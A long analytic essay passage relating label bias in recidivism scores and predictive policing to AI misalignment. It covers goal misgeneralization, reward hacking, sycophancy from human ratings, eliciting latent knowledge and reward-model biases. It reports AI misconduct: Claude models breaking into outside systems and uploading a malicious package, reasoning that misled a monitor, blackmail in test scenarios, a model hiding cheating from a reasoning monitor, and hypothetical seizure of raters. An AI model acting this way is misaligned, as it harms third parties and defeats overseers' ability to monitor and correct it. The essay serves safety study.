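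*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analysed the process mathematically. For example, suppose two areas have equal amounts of crime, police record only the crimes they find on patrol, and the records begin with 60 crimes in area A and 40 in area B. If police divide their patrols in proportion to the records, 60% of patrols go to A and find about 60% of the new crimes. On average, the split in the records stays at 60 to 40 however many crimes police add, so the new data seem to confirm the old.

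If police instead send every patrol to the area with more recorded crime, all the new records come from A. Its share of the records rises to 80% after 100 more crimes and to 87% after another 100. Ensign and colleagues showed that even if police divide patrols in proportion to the records, A's share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run if A really has slightly more crime.

Using the software can therefore widen a specification gap even if the software does no searching. This partly supports Christian's thesis, because a system can worsen the label it depends on. But the software isn't trained to cause this change. Each round of training fits the model to existing records and doesn't reward it for its effect on future ones. If patrols in A deterred crime and the number of records there fell, the same training would produce lower forecasts for A.

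Reinforcement learning could reward an agent for its effect on arrest records. Suppose an agent assigns patrols and receives a reward for every arrest over the following year. Training would favour any plan that led to more arrests, including one that provoked offences. If the agent were rewarded for accurate forecasts instead, it could do well by sending every patrol to A and predicting that all new records would come from there.

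The policing loop is also easier to correct, at least in the simple case. Police know where they sent patrols, so an analyst can divide the crimes found by the number of patrols and see that the two areas have the same rate. Ensign and colleagues proposed a similar correction that gives less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. Training a forecasting model on the corrected records doesn't reward it for finding new ways to influence them, but optimization would still push an agent with a corrected reward toward any remaining flaw.

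People can supply some of that pressure when they choose between models. Suppose a police department tries two programs. One sends every patrol to A and predicts that all new recorded crime will be there, so it is always right. The other divides patrols equally between the areas and is right about the location of a new crime half the time. If the department keeps the more accurate program, it selects the one that makes its own forecasts come true, although nobody designed or trained either program to do that. Over many programs and many years, such choices could gradually select for software that shapes its own data.

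## Goals, planning and concealment

If a forecasting program's own forecasts send every patrol to one area, it will always be right, but it has no plan to shape the records. The failures that alignment researchers fear most involve systems that pursue an outcome, change their plans when something blocks them and sometimes hide what they are doing. Critics of Christian's thesis say that a risk score does none of these things. Whether they are right depends partly on how a goal is defined, because under a loose enough definition even a formula with six weights might have one.

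### Weaker and stronger senses of "goal"

In the minimal sense, which Dung uses, a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps people predict what it does. This definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and it usually applies when a system heads for the same state from many different situations and returns to it after a disturbance. Dung adds that such goals don't exist only in the observer's mind, because the patterns of behaviour are real.

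Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either it is an "agent", which acts to earn some reward, or it is a "device", which follows a rule that aims at nothing. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the calculation averages over them:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

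p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here τ is the observed behaviour, R is a possible reward, d is a possible rule, and η is the probability assigned to each reward or rule before anyone observed the system. If the first number is larger on average, the system counts as goal-directed.

Suppose a program goes through ten mazes with four exits each, and always picks the exit with cheese behind it. If every fixed rule for choosing exits seemed equally likely beforehand, the device explanation gives this behaviour a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If there were 100 equally likely goals, one of them cheese, and an agent with that goal always reaches it, the agent explanation gives a probability of at least one in 100. The agent explanation therefore makes the behaviour about 10,000 times more probable.

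A thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense because it keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't work out how to reach that temperature. To have a goal in a stronger sense, a system must represent an outcome and choose its steps because they lead to that outcome.

A recidivism model hardly has a goal even in the minimal sense. People can predict its output much better by reading its weights than by assuming that it "aims" to predict rearrest. If police start making twice as many arrests, the formula still gives the same score to everyone with the same facts. Developers have to retrain it to make it accurate again.

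The boat in CoastRunners has a minimal goal: assuming that it seeks points is enough to predict that it will return to the lagoon's targets after a crash. It may not plan, since training could produce the same behaviour as a large set of reactions to what is on the screen. Chess programs that search through possible moves do plan, so game-playing systems are spread over much of the scale.

Current language-model agents can plan over many steps in the real world. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to buy a number. When that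 failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Claude worked back from an outcome to the steps it required and found an alternative when one failed, which is planning in the stronger sense. But it pursued that outcome as part of an exercise that people had assigned, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it.

### The wrong goal from the right reward

A system that pursues goals can fail even when its designers have specified the reward correctly. In one such failure, called goal misgeneralization, a trained system in new situations pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *CoinRun* (2023) defines this in terms of the true reward R and some other reward R′. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing R′ both in training and in new environments, but this coincides with maximizing R only in training.

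CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

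The reward was specified correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the agent picked up the goal that was apparently easier to learn. Describing the coin's value more carefully would not have changed this.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains evidence against that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples, worth 1 point each, while avoiding monsters. It lost 1 point each time it collided with one. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only apples had earned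 points in training, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well in the short episodes.

Correct examples have the same limit as correct rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the unknown values in an expression and then works out the answer. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When a user then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?"

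In some cases the reward doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so this is a failure only if the designers meant lines.

The counterpart of goal misgeneralization in social prediction is an unrepresentative sample rather than label bias. More representative training data can help with both. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and when they used training episodes of 100 steps, the other agent stopped collecting excess shields. A risk score can go wrong in the same way even with perfect labels. Suppose a county trains a score on a complete record of who reoffended,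 then shares it with a second county where police arrest people twice as often for the same conduct. A long arrest record indicates less crime in the second county, so the score would overestimate the risk from people who have one.

However, a risk score doesn't competently pursue a different goal, which Shah and colleagues require. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a guide that knew the order. When they replaced the guide with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was far less harmful. The court in the detention example also did worse than chance, since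 it stopped fewer reoffenders by using the score than it would have by choosing at random. But the court made only one choice, whereas the agent kept making things worse by acting skilfully.

Goal misgeneralization is a clear exception to the claim in premise 4 that lessons about how to fix label bias carry over to advanced AI. The most direct fix for a biased label is a better target, but the coin-collecting agent was already trained on the right one.

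### Means that serve many ends

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, earning points only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests, although the extra keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues had studied designers who mistakenly reward a means as if it were an end, but this agent came to pursue a means for its own sake even though it was rewarded only for the end.

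An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal, as the keys did in training. The usual argument for fearing instrumental goals in advanced AI, which Dung sets out, rests on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying in operation and gaining power or resources are useful for a wide range of final goals. If both are true, a very capable system might resist being shut down even if nobody gave it a goal that mentions shutdown. Dung does not evaluate the theses, and a specification gap alone doesn't establish either.

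Neither thesis applies much to a risk score. The formula's only output is a number about a defendant, and ordinary training on past cases would not reward it for a number that brought in money or led the county to renew its contract.

Mythos 5's search for money is a real but narrow example of a system seeking resources as a means to an end. The model sought the money for a single phone number, and turned to free email when it couldn't get any. The incident doesn't show the broader pattern in the convergence thesis, which is that capable systems will tend to accumulate resources because more of them are nearly always useful. In some of the other incidents, models even tried to stop the task they had been given.

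The evidence about avoiding shutdown is harder to interpret. In an invented scenario that Anthropic used for testing, Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail a fictional user. Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes an attempt to run similar tests, with emails revealing that a new model would replace the current one and that an engineer was having an affair. Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that this looked like a test, and did so again after Scale changed all the names. It stopped mentioning a test in its reasoning only after Scale had disguised the scenario several more times.

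These scenarios also leave the motive unclear. In Scale's emails, the replacement would have fewer ethical safeguards, which gives the model a reason to object other than self-preservation. In Anthropic's prompt, every alternative, such as appealing to the chief executive, was impossible or had already failed. A model that blackmails someone under those conditions may be protecting itself or completing the story set up in the prompt.

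### Failing because of greater ability

Undesirable behaviour can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong goal. A chess program that loses to mediocre opponents may be trying to win but playing badly. Dung's test for telling the two causes apart is whether greater capability makes a system behave worse. If it does, the cause must be misalignment. Dung's example is the CoastRunners agent, since a weaker agent might never have found the high-scoring circle in the lagoon and might have raced as intended.

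*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument about agents that plan using an internal model of the world. A better model normally makes an agent more competent in new situations. But if the agent's internal estimate of what earns reward is systematically biased, a better model can make things worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

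Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rearrest model also seems to meet Dung's test. Adding the policing district made it better at forecasting rearrest but, under some assumptions about crime, worse at ranking reoffenders. One of Dung's own examples suggests a reply to the objection that an extra input is information, not ability. In that example, a language model that has learned subtler patterns in text detects that answers to certain questions often allude to racist stereotypes, and reproduces them, whereas a weaker model would have missed the pattern. If that language model is misaligned, so is the rearrest model that includes the district, provided its designers wanted to predict crime.

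As stated, the test covers too many cases. It treats ability as a single quantity, which implies that when a more capable system fails where a less capable one doesn't, the cause can't be a lack of ability. But suppose two delivery robots have the same outdated map, which shows a bridge that has since collapsed. The robot with the small battery stops short of the river, and the one with the large battery drives in. The second robot fails because it is more capable, but it has the right goal and lacks only the knowledge that the bridge is gone. To exclude such cases, the test needs a second condition, that the system could have done what its designers wanted. Dung separately suggests something like this condition by pointing out that racing normally is easier than finding the exact loop that beats it.

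The rearrest model doesn't clearly meet the second condition, because no model can work out from rearrest records alone who reoffended, whereas the boat could have raced. Shah and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a system is capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well faster than they could teach the task from scratch. Given true labels, developers could quickly refit a three-input formula to predict crime, but they could build a new one just as quickly, so the comparison reveals little about what the formula could already do.

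The rearrest result does establish that the model was fitted to the wrong target, because with a correct label and enough data, an extra input can't make the forecasts worse on average. This supports premise 3, the claim that biased labels and bad rewards have the same structure. It gives no reason to think that the model has a goal in either sense, because even a formula with no goal can do worse on the true target as its inputs improve.

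### How much a wrong target explains

Gray Swan, a start-up that tracks how often AI agents cheat, traces much of the cheating to training. A model that developers reward for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that this habit "can be a large source of misalignment" and that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems elsewhere. A wrong target explains how the habit begins, because the developers wanted the task done but rewarded passing the check. It doesn't explain why a model would misbehave where cheating earns nothing. For that, the habit has to generalize, as "go right" did in CoinRun. Gray Swan's cheating rates can't confirm that it does, because they measure how often finished models cheat, not what cheating in training leads to.

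An experiment at OpenAI fits the pattern of label bias more closely. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* describes how researchers used GPT-4o to check another model's reasoning for signs of cheating, which was often easy because the reasoning contained phrases like "Let's hack." When they penalized such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped stating this in its reasoning. Before the penalty, for example, it wrote that it would make a set of software tests skip themselves. Afterwards, it listed several possible strategies and left out the intention to cheat.

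The penalty applied only to cheating that showed in the model's reasoning, much as arrest records cover only crimes that police learn about. A wrong target explains the result, since the researchers wanted less cheating but penalized the mention of it. The training also increased γ, the share of cases that escape the record, because cheating without an admission avoided the penalty. Fitting a risk score to old arrest records doesn't have this effect, since it doesn't help anyone escape arrest.

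Training removed the sentences that lowered the model's score and kept the behaviour that raised it, so a system can come to hide its conduct from overseers without planning to deceive them.

thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report on Google's model of that name, quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors, which it adopted to keep the reasoning useful for spotting misalignment. The same review notes that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, at some cost to its performance on hard tasks. That ability is closer to what critics have in mind when they speak of concealment, and a parole formula has nothing like it.

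A wrong target explains less about the break-ins at Anthropic. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also left a specification gap, because the evaluators wanted the text from a simulated machine but didn't say which systems were off limits.

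If that gap were the whole explanation, closing it should have changed what the models did. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

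Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When other copies of the model saw each piece of evidence without the history of the task, they were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Better instructions would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack, but they seem a weak remedy for a model that explains away what it is told.

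The wrong target might still be in the rewards used to train Mythos 5. Anthropic looked there but did not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning occurred in some training runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Additional alignment training reduced it on a separate test. These results are at least as consistent with the rewards having failed to remove the bias as with their having produced it.

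Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Even so, one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A risk score can weigh an input wrongly, but it gives no reasons that could mislead an overseer. (The label "new criminal activity" on a forecast of arrests may mislead a judge, but people wrote it.)

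Such incidents seem to be rare overall but fairly common in the situation that produced them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may be different on real systems.

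### Whether to keep the two problems apart

Paul Christiano had already run OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him about the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2022 post, he argued that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive" systems, and that people who found these frustrating would turn against alignment itself. He still saw value in applying alignment techniques to present systems, which he wrote could motivate and ground work that might later help avoid "higher-stakes failures like an AI takeover".

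Stephen Casper called his answer "a reply but not an objection". He accepted the worry about backlash but opposed the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications, including bias and fairness. He argued that these problems matter in themselves, and he found it hard to imagine people solving them without developing tools and policies that would help with more dangerous systems. He also thought that when safety researchers dismiss such work, they lose potential allies and cause far more backlash than inoffensive chatbots do.

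Christiano worries about how people will see the field, so he could fully accept premise 3 and still want to keep the names separate. Casper's argument bears more directly on premise 4. He supports it with examples of different benefits. He expects self-driving cars to yield methods for robustness and anomaly detection, and recommender systems to yield better ways of inferring what people truly want. He expects discriminatory AI to lead to laws and precedents that define harm and give people some recourse. California's counties could already use such rules, because they lack guidance on what to do when a risk tool tests badly.

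Those lessons for institutions could be valuable for advanced AI even if a risk score and an agent fail for different reasons. They help much less with the technical problems of planning and concealment. To learn whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it will do, or whether an agent will stop when the evidence shows it should, researchers have to study systems that reason and act. Many such systems are already in use, so Casper's advice to learn from near-term applications applies better to language-model agents than to parole scores.

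## Human ratings as biased labels

Developers train many language models partly on records of human decisions, which are also used to build parole scores. A rater who marks one of two answers as better produces a label, just as a police officer does by making an arrest. If raters make systematic mistakes, the training data for advanced AI contains label bias in the literal sense, not just by analogy.

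### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers start with a capable model trained to predict text. Its answers follow the patterns in its data rather than anyone's idea of a good answer. The developers write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and pay raters to apply them. For each prompt, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one.

The developers then train a reward model on these choices. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, which they modify so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. As Christian and colleagues explained in their 2025 paper, reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

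Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score should be about 1 point higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the prompt and the two answers as the inputs and the rater's choice as the label.

In the final step, the reward model stands in for the raters, who could not judge every answer themselves. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize the following quantity, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* compares to an economist's utility with an adjustment cost:

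average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). A smaller λ therefore means greater optimization pressure.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the raters' choices are still the target. Others replace the raters with an AI judge. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots, and that the language model can learn to cater to the judge's preferences.

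A hypothetical case of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shows what these steps do to a biased label. A user states a false belief. Answer A corrects it, and answer B politely agrees. Almost everyone would say on reflection that A is better, but raters pick B 60% of the time. An accurate reward model will score B about 0.41 higher. If the original model gave each answer half the time, training with λ = 1 makes it give B 60% of the time, which matches the raters. Training with λ = 0.1 makes it give B 98% of the time.

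A modest bias among raters can become almost uniform behaviour in the trained AI, even if the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly. A court can similarly turn a small difference in risk scores into a decision to detain one person and release another.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with wordiness and exaggerated politeness as surface traits that go along with high ratings without making an answer better. Their explanation is that a reward model reduces many human concerns to one number, which still captures the traits that are easy to measure. Agreeing with a user is also easier than reasoning well, so training shifts toward agreement.

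### Why a slightly wrong reward might be lethal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best explanation of their ratings will therefore include these errors, so a system that learns faithfully from the ratings will learn an inaccurate description of what people want. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill them.

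Most of this argument also applies to a rearrest score, which learns the errors in its labels. But the conclusion about death doesn't follow from label bias alone, because a court that perfectly follows a rearrest score does limited harm.

Yudkowsky supports the conclusion in nearby points on the list. He argues that a system can earn a high reward by doing what its operators want, but also by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them, so a high reward isn't reliable evidence that an action was good. He also argues that nobody knows of a test of a camera's images that, if passed, guarantees that the people outside the picture are safe.

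In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue, Eli Tyre tells the alignment researcher John Wentworth that he doesn't understand point 20. Tyre accepts that raters have systematic biases and that the reward model will be wrong in some places. He expects people to lose some value there, but he asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

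Wentworth answers that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests the data are nearly right, whereas he thinks ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. He thinks Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation", since a reward that is approximately right everywhere does no great harm.

This fits the earlier bound that choosing by reward loses at most 2C if the reward for every available option is wrong by at most C. The bound depends on the largest error among all available options, but ordinary tests of a reward model measure the average error on familiar ones. If a reward model is right about 999,999 options and overrates one by 1,000 points, its average error is only 0.001 points. Someone who checks a few hundred options at random will almost certainly miss the overrated one, but an optimizer that can choose any of them may well pick it.

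Tyre was not convinced that approximation is harmless. At 20, he had tried to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted toward easy books. He saw page count as simply an imperfect measure of what he cared about. But his example also fits Wentworth's description fairly well. Page count may have been a reasonable guide among the books he was already reading, but it became a bad one when he used it to choose new books.

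The two men disagreed more seriously about whether ratings would go badly wrong in situations that an AI would actually reach. Wentworth began with everyday evidence, some of it from memory. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of what a visitor remembers, and people underestimate how unhappy a long commute will make them. A commenter added that most people would say there is no limit to what is worth paying to save one child from leukaemia. These errors in ratings are systematic but far from lethal.

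In Wentworth's lethal cases, a powerful system optimizes for the rating process itself. It might arrange the world to look good in a few snapshots, force the raters to press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objected that developers would penalize such behaviour in training; for example, the real raters would mark down a simulated AI that seized simulated raters.

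Wentworth replied that the system can learn the wrong lesson from this penalty. In the simulation, it can refrain from seizing the raters because it reasons that doing so would earn a bad rating from the real people outside. After deployment, the same reasoning gives it a reason to seize the real raters, because it would then receive excellent ratings. The system needs only an accurate model of where ratings come from to behave this way. It doesn't have to plan ahead for its release or deceive anyone during training.

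Tyre still thought that training might instil simpler motives, such as an aversion to hurting people, before a system understood the rating process in any detail. For this to keep people safe, the system has to generalize from penalties for stabbing and shooting to something like respect for people's bodies, but not to "do whatever earns a good rating". He also suspected that GPT-4, which is fairly general, works more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb than like a planner with a single goal. Wentworth expects general systems to plan toward concepts they have learned. Wherever ratings and happiness differ in training, pursuing ratings gets more reward, so he expects training to select ratings as the concept the system pursues.

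Point 20 describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for the ratings. It leaves open whether training produces such a system, which seems to be the main crux. Wentworth himself says that the point is compatible with simply training an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people and getting what one wanted. Current agents clearly plan, as the break-ins at Anthropic showed, but we can't tell from this whether they are aiming to do the task or to get a good rating.

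Another commenter, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, disputed the mathematics. If a reward equals the true value plus an independent error, and very large errors are rarer than very large true values, then selecting more strongly for reward keeps raising the true value. Others replied that errors in a misspecified reward are not independent of the true value, and the commenter agreed that independence was probably the weakest assumption. Label bias is systematic by definition, so it is unlikely to satisfy that assumption.

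### Learning to predict the rater

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a related worry precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by imagining an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos should rate well. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it.

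The raters want to know whether the diamond is still there, so the developers add a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's calculations. They train it on easy cases where people are confident of the answer. The reporter could learn to be either a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor has computed into an answer, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

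The direct translator and the human simulator both do well on easy cases, but they give different answers when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow. Label bias makes training more likely to produce the simulator, which is the wrong one. Suppose people label 10,000 answers, and a reflection in the glass fools them in 50 cases. Training marks the translator wrong 50 times and never marks the simulator wrong. Christiano and colleagues say that any human mistake favours the simulator, but strictly this is true only of mistakes the simulator can predict. A rater's random slip of the finger counts equally against both methods, so the damage here, as in the courts, comes from systematic error.

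Even with perfect labels, the two methods would score equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains the same difficulty for general readers. In its comic example, a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe assures him that it is honest. When he asks for a brilliant insight, it tells him that his outgroup causes all problems. Everyday sycophancy could be a mild form of the same behavior, although an agreeable chatbot may just have learned that agreement scores well, without modeling the user in detail.

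A model trained on rearrest also reproduces the process that created its labels, in this case policing. But it contains no better answer, because its data don't show who reoffended and escaped arrest. The vault's predictor does contain the missing fact, so developers might be able to extract the truth from it, which no one can do with a parole formula. However, the same information lets the system find plans that fool its raters.

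The diamond story is a thought experiment about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even if the predictor reasons in an inconvenient way, so they don't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### What reward models have learned

Studies of real reward models have found large departures from human judgment, though biased ratings don't explain all of them. In 2025, Christian and colleagues studied ten open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, because no major laboratory had released its own. They had each model score thousands of people, things and concepts as answers to the question of what is the greatest ever. They then compared the scores with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made between pairs of the same items.

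The average correlation between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This means a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. The correlation between models was higher, at 0.55, but they still ordered more than a fifth of pairs differently.

| Item | Rank among website users | Average rank among reward models |
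|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | about 48 | about 634 |
| Sex | about 70 | about 2,023 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The website's users were volunteers and probably not typical of the public. They also saw pictures and could ask for context, while the models scored words alone. A low score for "sex" could be sensible caution about a word that is suitable in some answers and not in others. The score for "Black people" is much harder to defend.

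Christian and colleagues suggest that names of identity groups appear too often in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so the reward model learns to penalize the names themselves. If they are right, each label may have been correct, because the rejected answers really were hateful. The fault would be an unrepresentative sample, with too few good answers that mention these groups. Developers would need to add more of those answers, because relabelling the existing ones would not help.

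The way developers ask for ratings may add another bias. When the researchers asked for the best thing ever, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and the pattern tended to reverse when they asked for the worst thing. Raters normally choose the better answer rather than the worse one, so reward models may distinguish least finely among the bad answers that safety training is meant to prevent. The models also tended to favour common words, even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was.

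That preference for common words hinted that something had influenced the reward models before any rater was involved. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by comparing reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question, along with lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as success and ability) or "communion" (such as love and friendship). Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to agency words, and Gemma-based models to communion words. On average, the ten top-scoring words included 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models and none for the Gemma-based ones.

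The researchers found the same difference in the original language models. They then trained their own reward models from one small model from each family, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed with training, but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close. With models from a third family, Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000 comparisons. One pair of models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed greatly, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve features of the original language model.

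If two reward models learn from the same ratings and still disagree, at least one of them must get some of its values from something other than the raters. Of the three parts of forecast error described earlier, this bias belongs to the one that comes from how a model learns, which more data can reduce. So Christian's own recent work documents a gap between reward models and human preferences that would exist even if every rating were correct. This supports his view that reward models are poor stand-ins for what people want, but gives less support to the idea that biased labels are the common cause.

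### True and spurious reward

The split of a learned reward into true and spurious parts in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* applies whatever the source of the spurious part. As a formula, it is:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, α is the weight on the true part, and s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, such as agreement with the user. In the paper's example, α is 0.6 and the model can give three answers.

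| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability, q | Spurious score, s | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful while the third answer is rare. But the third has the highest reward, and sufficiently strong optimization makes the model give it every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4.

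According to the formula for the trained model's probabilities, acceptability first rises as λ decreases, to 0.82 at λ = 0.1 and 0.86 at λ = 0.03, because training shifts probability from the second answer to the first. It then drops to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005, as probability shifts to the third answer. The over-optimization experiments found the same rise and fall in language models. A developer who stopped at λ = 0.03 would have a clearly better model than the original, even though the reward used to train it scores the worst of the three answers highest.

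### Cures when a model surpasses its raters

In health care, researchers could check a label against a better measure, because a blood test doesn't depend on what a patient's care has cost. Some AI tasks allow an even better check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and success means passing a sound proof checker, the gap between the objective and the aim can disappear. The checker works the same way whether or not any human could have found the proof.

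Most advice and plans have no such checker. Yudkowsky argues that people can't judge a powerful system's output by inspecting it, since the system searches options they would never consider and its actions take effect in a world they only partly understand. In his view, if people can fully foresee an AI's plans in some domain, the AI is much weaker than humans in that domain. Proofs are an exception, because checking a proof is often far easier than discovering it. People could wait and measure a plan's results, as a hospital can count illnesses a year later, but by then the plan has already had its effects.

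Christiano and colleagues consider giving the vault more cameras and more attentive raters. They think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it, because it might fail against a sophisticated enough plan and because adding ever more sensors to protect a diamond from its own guard seems dangerously unstable to them.

Switching labels worked for the hospital because its developers already had records of illness. When a language model outperforms its raters, developers may have no better label to switch to. An AI judge can read more than a person can, but its ratings are another model's approximation of what people value.

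Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing one overall objective with many specific requirements, each with its own data and its own threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving car, for example, would have to imitate human driving well enough on ordinary roads and avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Doing better on ordinary roads would not make up for failing in emergencies. Developers would train the system on some requirements and test it on others it had never encountered.

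They also prove how much testing is enough. Violations are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by squaring the amount by which the system misses each threshold. To estimate within ε, with probability 1 − δ, how much worse a system does on the full range of requirements than on its training requirements, it suffices to sample

N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, and the same numbers again from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. These are feasible numbers for a large company.

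The guarantee covers only requirements drawn from the same source. If the same raters judge whether the system meets each one, a mistake they all make will affect the new requirements as well as the old. Checks on COMPAS had this flaw when they used rearrest data to test a model of rearrest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is still an open problem.

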